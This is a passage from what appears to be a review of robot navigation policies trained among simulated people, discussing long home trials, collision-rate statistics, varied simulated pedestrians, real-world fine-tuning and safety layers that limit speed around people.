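No published trial of a policy trained with simulated people appears to have run for several days in residents' own homes, or to have included children, older people or pets. Gervet and colleagues used real homes, but their robot only looked for objects. In the home experiment with a nervous dog, the researchers steered the robot themselves. The handover and care studies described earlier included real participants, but the sessions were short, and the participants were able-bodied or young wherever the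 researchers gave such details.

A longer test could give different results because people get used to a robot. A volunteer who has just met one will probably watch it closely and keep out of its way, but after a week a resident may step back from the fridge without looking. Results could also vary with age, since an older person may be unable to step aside quickly and a toddler may run towards the robot or grab it. These are predictions, but any of these behaviours would change how much the robot has to do to avoid contact.

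Rare collisions also take a long time to measure. If a robot has *n* encounters without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as about:

*3 / n*

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 clean encounters, that limit is roughly 15%. To show that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision, a robot would need about 3,000 in a row without one. At 20 encounters a day, that is 150 days in one home, or 15 days in each of ten homes. The test would have to start again, or become longer, after the first collision.

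Such a study would also raise privacy questions. Sacco and colleagues warn that a robot that locates people could be used for surveillance, and call for explicit consent and careful handling of data. Consent is harder to get in a home than in a laboratory because visitors and children come and go.

### More varied simulated people

The trial in *HA-VLN 2.0* gives the most direct evidence that practising with simulated people can help robots around real ones. Its training buildings contain 910 animated people in 428 areas, alone or in groups of up to four. Many do more than walk; for example, some climb stairs. But the trial compared training with these people to training with none, so it does not show how much of the gain came from their variety.

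Wang and colleagues' robot hit fewer simulated pedestrians when it trained on more of the city videos. Collisions with obstacles did not fall steadily, so the extra footage seems mainly to have improved how the robot dealt with people. Most of the improvement came from increasing the share of videos from a quarter to half. The team ran only the policy trained on all the footage on a physical robot, so the benefit of varied footage for safety around real people is inferred from simulation.

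Robots that learned by trial and error among the same pedestrians also succeeded more often in simulated episodes (91%) than those that learned only to imitate the person holding the camera (55%). The people filming rarely got into trouble, so their recordings contained few examples of how to get out of it.

For a home robot, the most useful variety would probably be in how simulated people respond to it, including how often they yield. Recorded city pedestrians provide little of this, because their movements do not react to the robot. The Monash study also suggests that the most human-looking partners may not be the best ones to practise with.

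### Learning from real encounters

A robot can also continue training on real-world data. Guo and colleagues first trained SocialNav on videos and simulated routes. They then used routes from real robots to adjust only the part that chooses the path, leaving the part that interprets images unchanged. They aimed to adapt the policy to real distances and movement without losing what it had learned about its surroundings.

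They tested different mixtures of training data in simulation:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Real robots only | 65.0% |
| Real robots and internet videos | 76.7% |
| The same, plus simulated routes | 82.2% |
| The same, plus questions and labels about the scenes | 84.4% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 86.1% |

Real data alone was clearly not enough. But every version used real data, so the results do not show how much worse the robot would have been without it. The team also did not repeat the comparison on the physical robot, where real data should matter most.

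The dressing experiments described earlier give better evidence. People rated the robot more highly when it had been retrained on trials with moving participants than when it had been trained only in simulation. Such data is hard to collect safely because the first participants have to work with a robot that still needs the training, so it has to move slowly or have a supervisor who can stop it.

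### A separate safety layer

A safety layer is a program that checks each movement the policy chooses and slows or blocks any that look dangerous. It acts while the robot is running, whereas a penalty in the reward only influences what the robot learns.

When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for coming within 1.2 m of a pedestrian, the share of simulated episodes with a pedestrian collision rose from 4.4% to 11.5%, and the robot spent more than twice as long within that distance. They do not explain why, but the result suggests that the reward alone may not keep a robot at a distance from people.

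JESSI's safety layer limits the robot's speed and turning so that its next position cannot overlap anything in the latest laser scan. The team compared, in simulation, a simple policy with and without the layer.

| Outcome | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Hit an obstacle | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| Hit a person | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.9% | 5.4% |

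The layer greatly reduced collisions with obstacles, but the robot left more journeys unfinished. The two versions also chose their movements in different ways, so the layer may not account for the whole difference. The test provides little evidence about whether the layer protects people, because the simulated pedestrians avoided the robot and there were hardly any collisions with them to prevent. The scan also shows only where people are now, and someone walking at 1.34 m/s moves about 34 cm in the quarter of a second between the robot's actions.

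A layer that protects people therefore has to allow for their movement. Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot at speed *v_p*. The robot is moving towards them at speed *v_r*, takes *t* seconds to start braking and then slows down at a rate *a*. To have stopped before they meet, it must start with a gap of at least:

*v_p (t + v_r/a) + v_r t + v_r²/(2a)*

The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped. The other two are the distances the robot covers before and during braking. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², which are assumed values, a person walking at 1.34 m/s requires these gaps:

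| Robot's speed | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 1.3 m/s | 3.1 m |
| 2.5 m/s, the limit in Habitat 3.0 | 7.2 m |

The last gap is longer than most rooms, so a robot that obeyed this rule could seldom use its full simulated speed at home. If it followed someone with 2 m between their centres, and their bodies were the size of those in Social-HM3D, it could travel at only about 0.6 m/s and would fall behind anyone walking at a normal pace. A designer could relax the rule while the person is walking away, but then the robot would have less room to stop if the person turned round.

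Slowing down makes a collision less forceful, but it also makes it harder for the robot to get out of the way, as in the one failure Wang and colleagues reported. Even a stationary robot in a narrow hallway can trip someone who has not seen it.

Wang and colleagues' physical trial also shows that a safety layer cannot make up for a poor policy. All three methods used the same collision monitor, yet the standard planner succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, compared with 19 for the best policy. The team does not report how often the monitor intervened, so the 19 successes cannot be credited to the policy alone.
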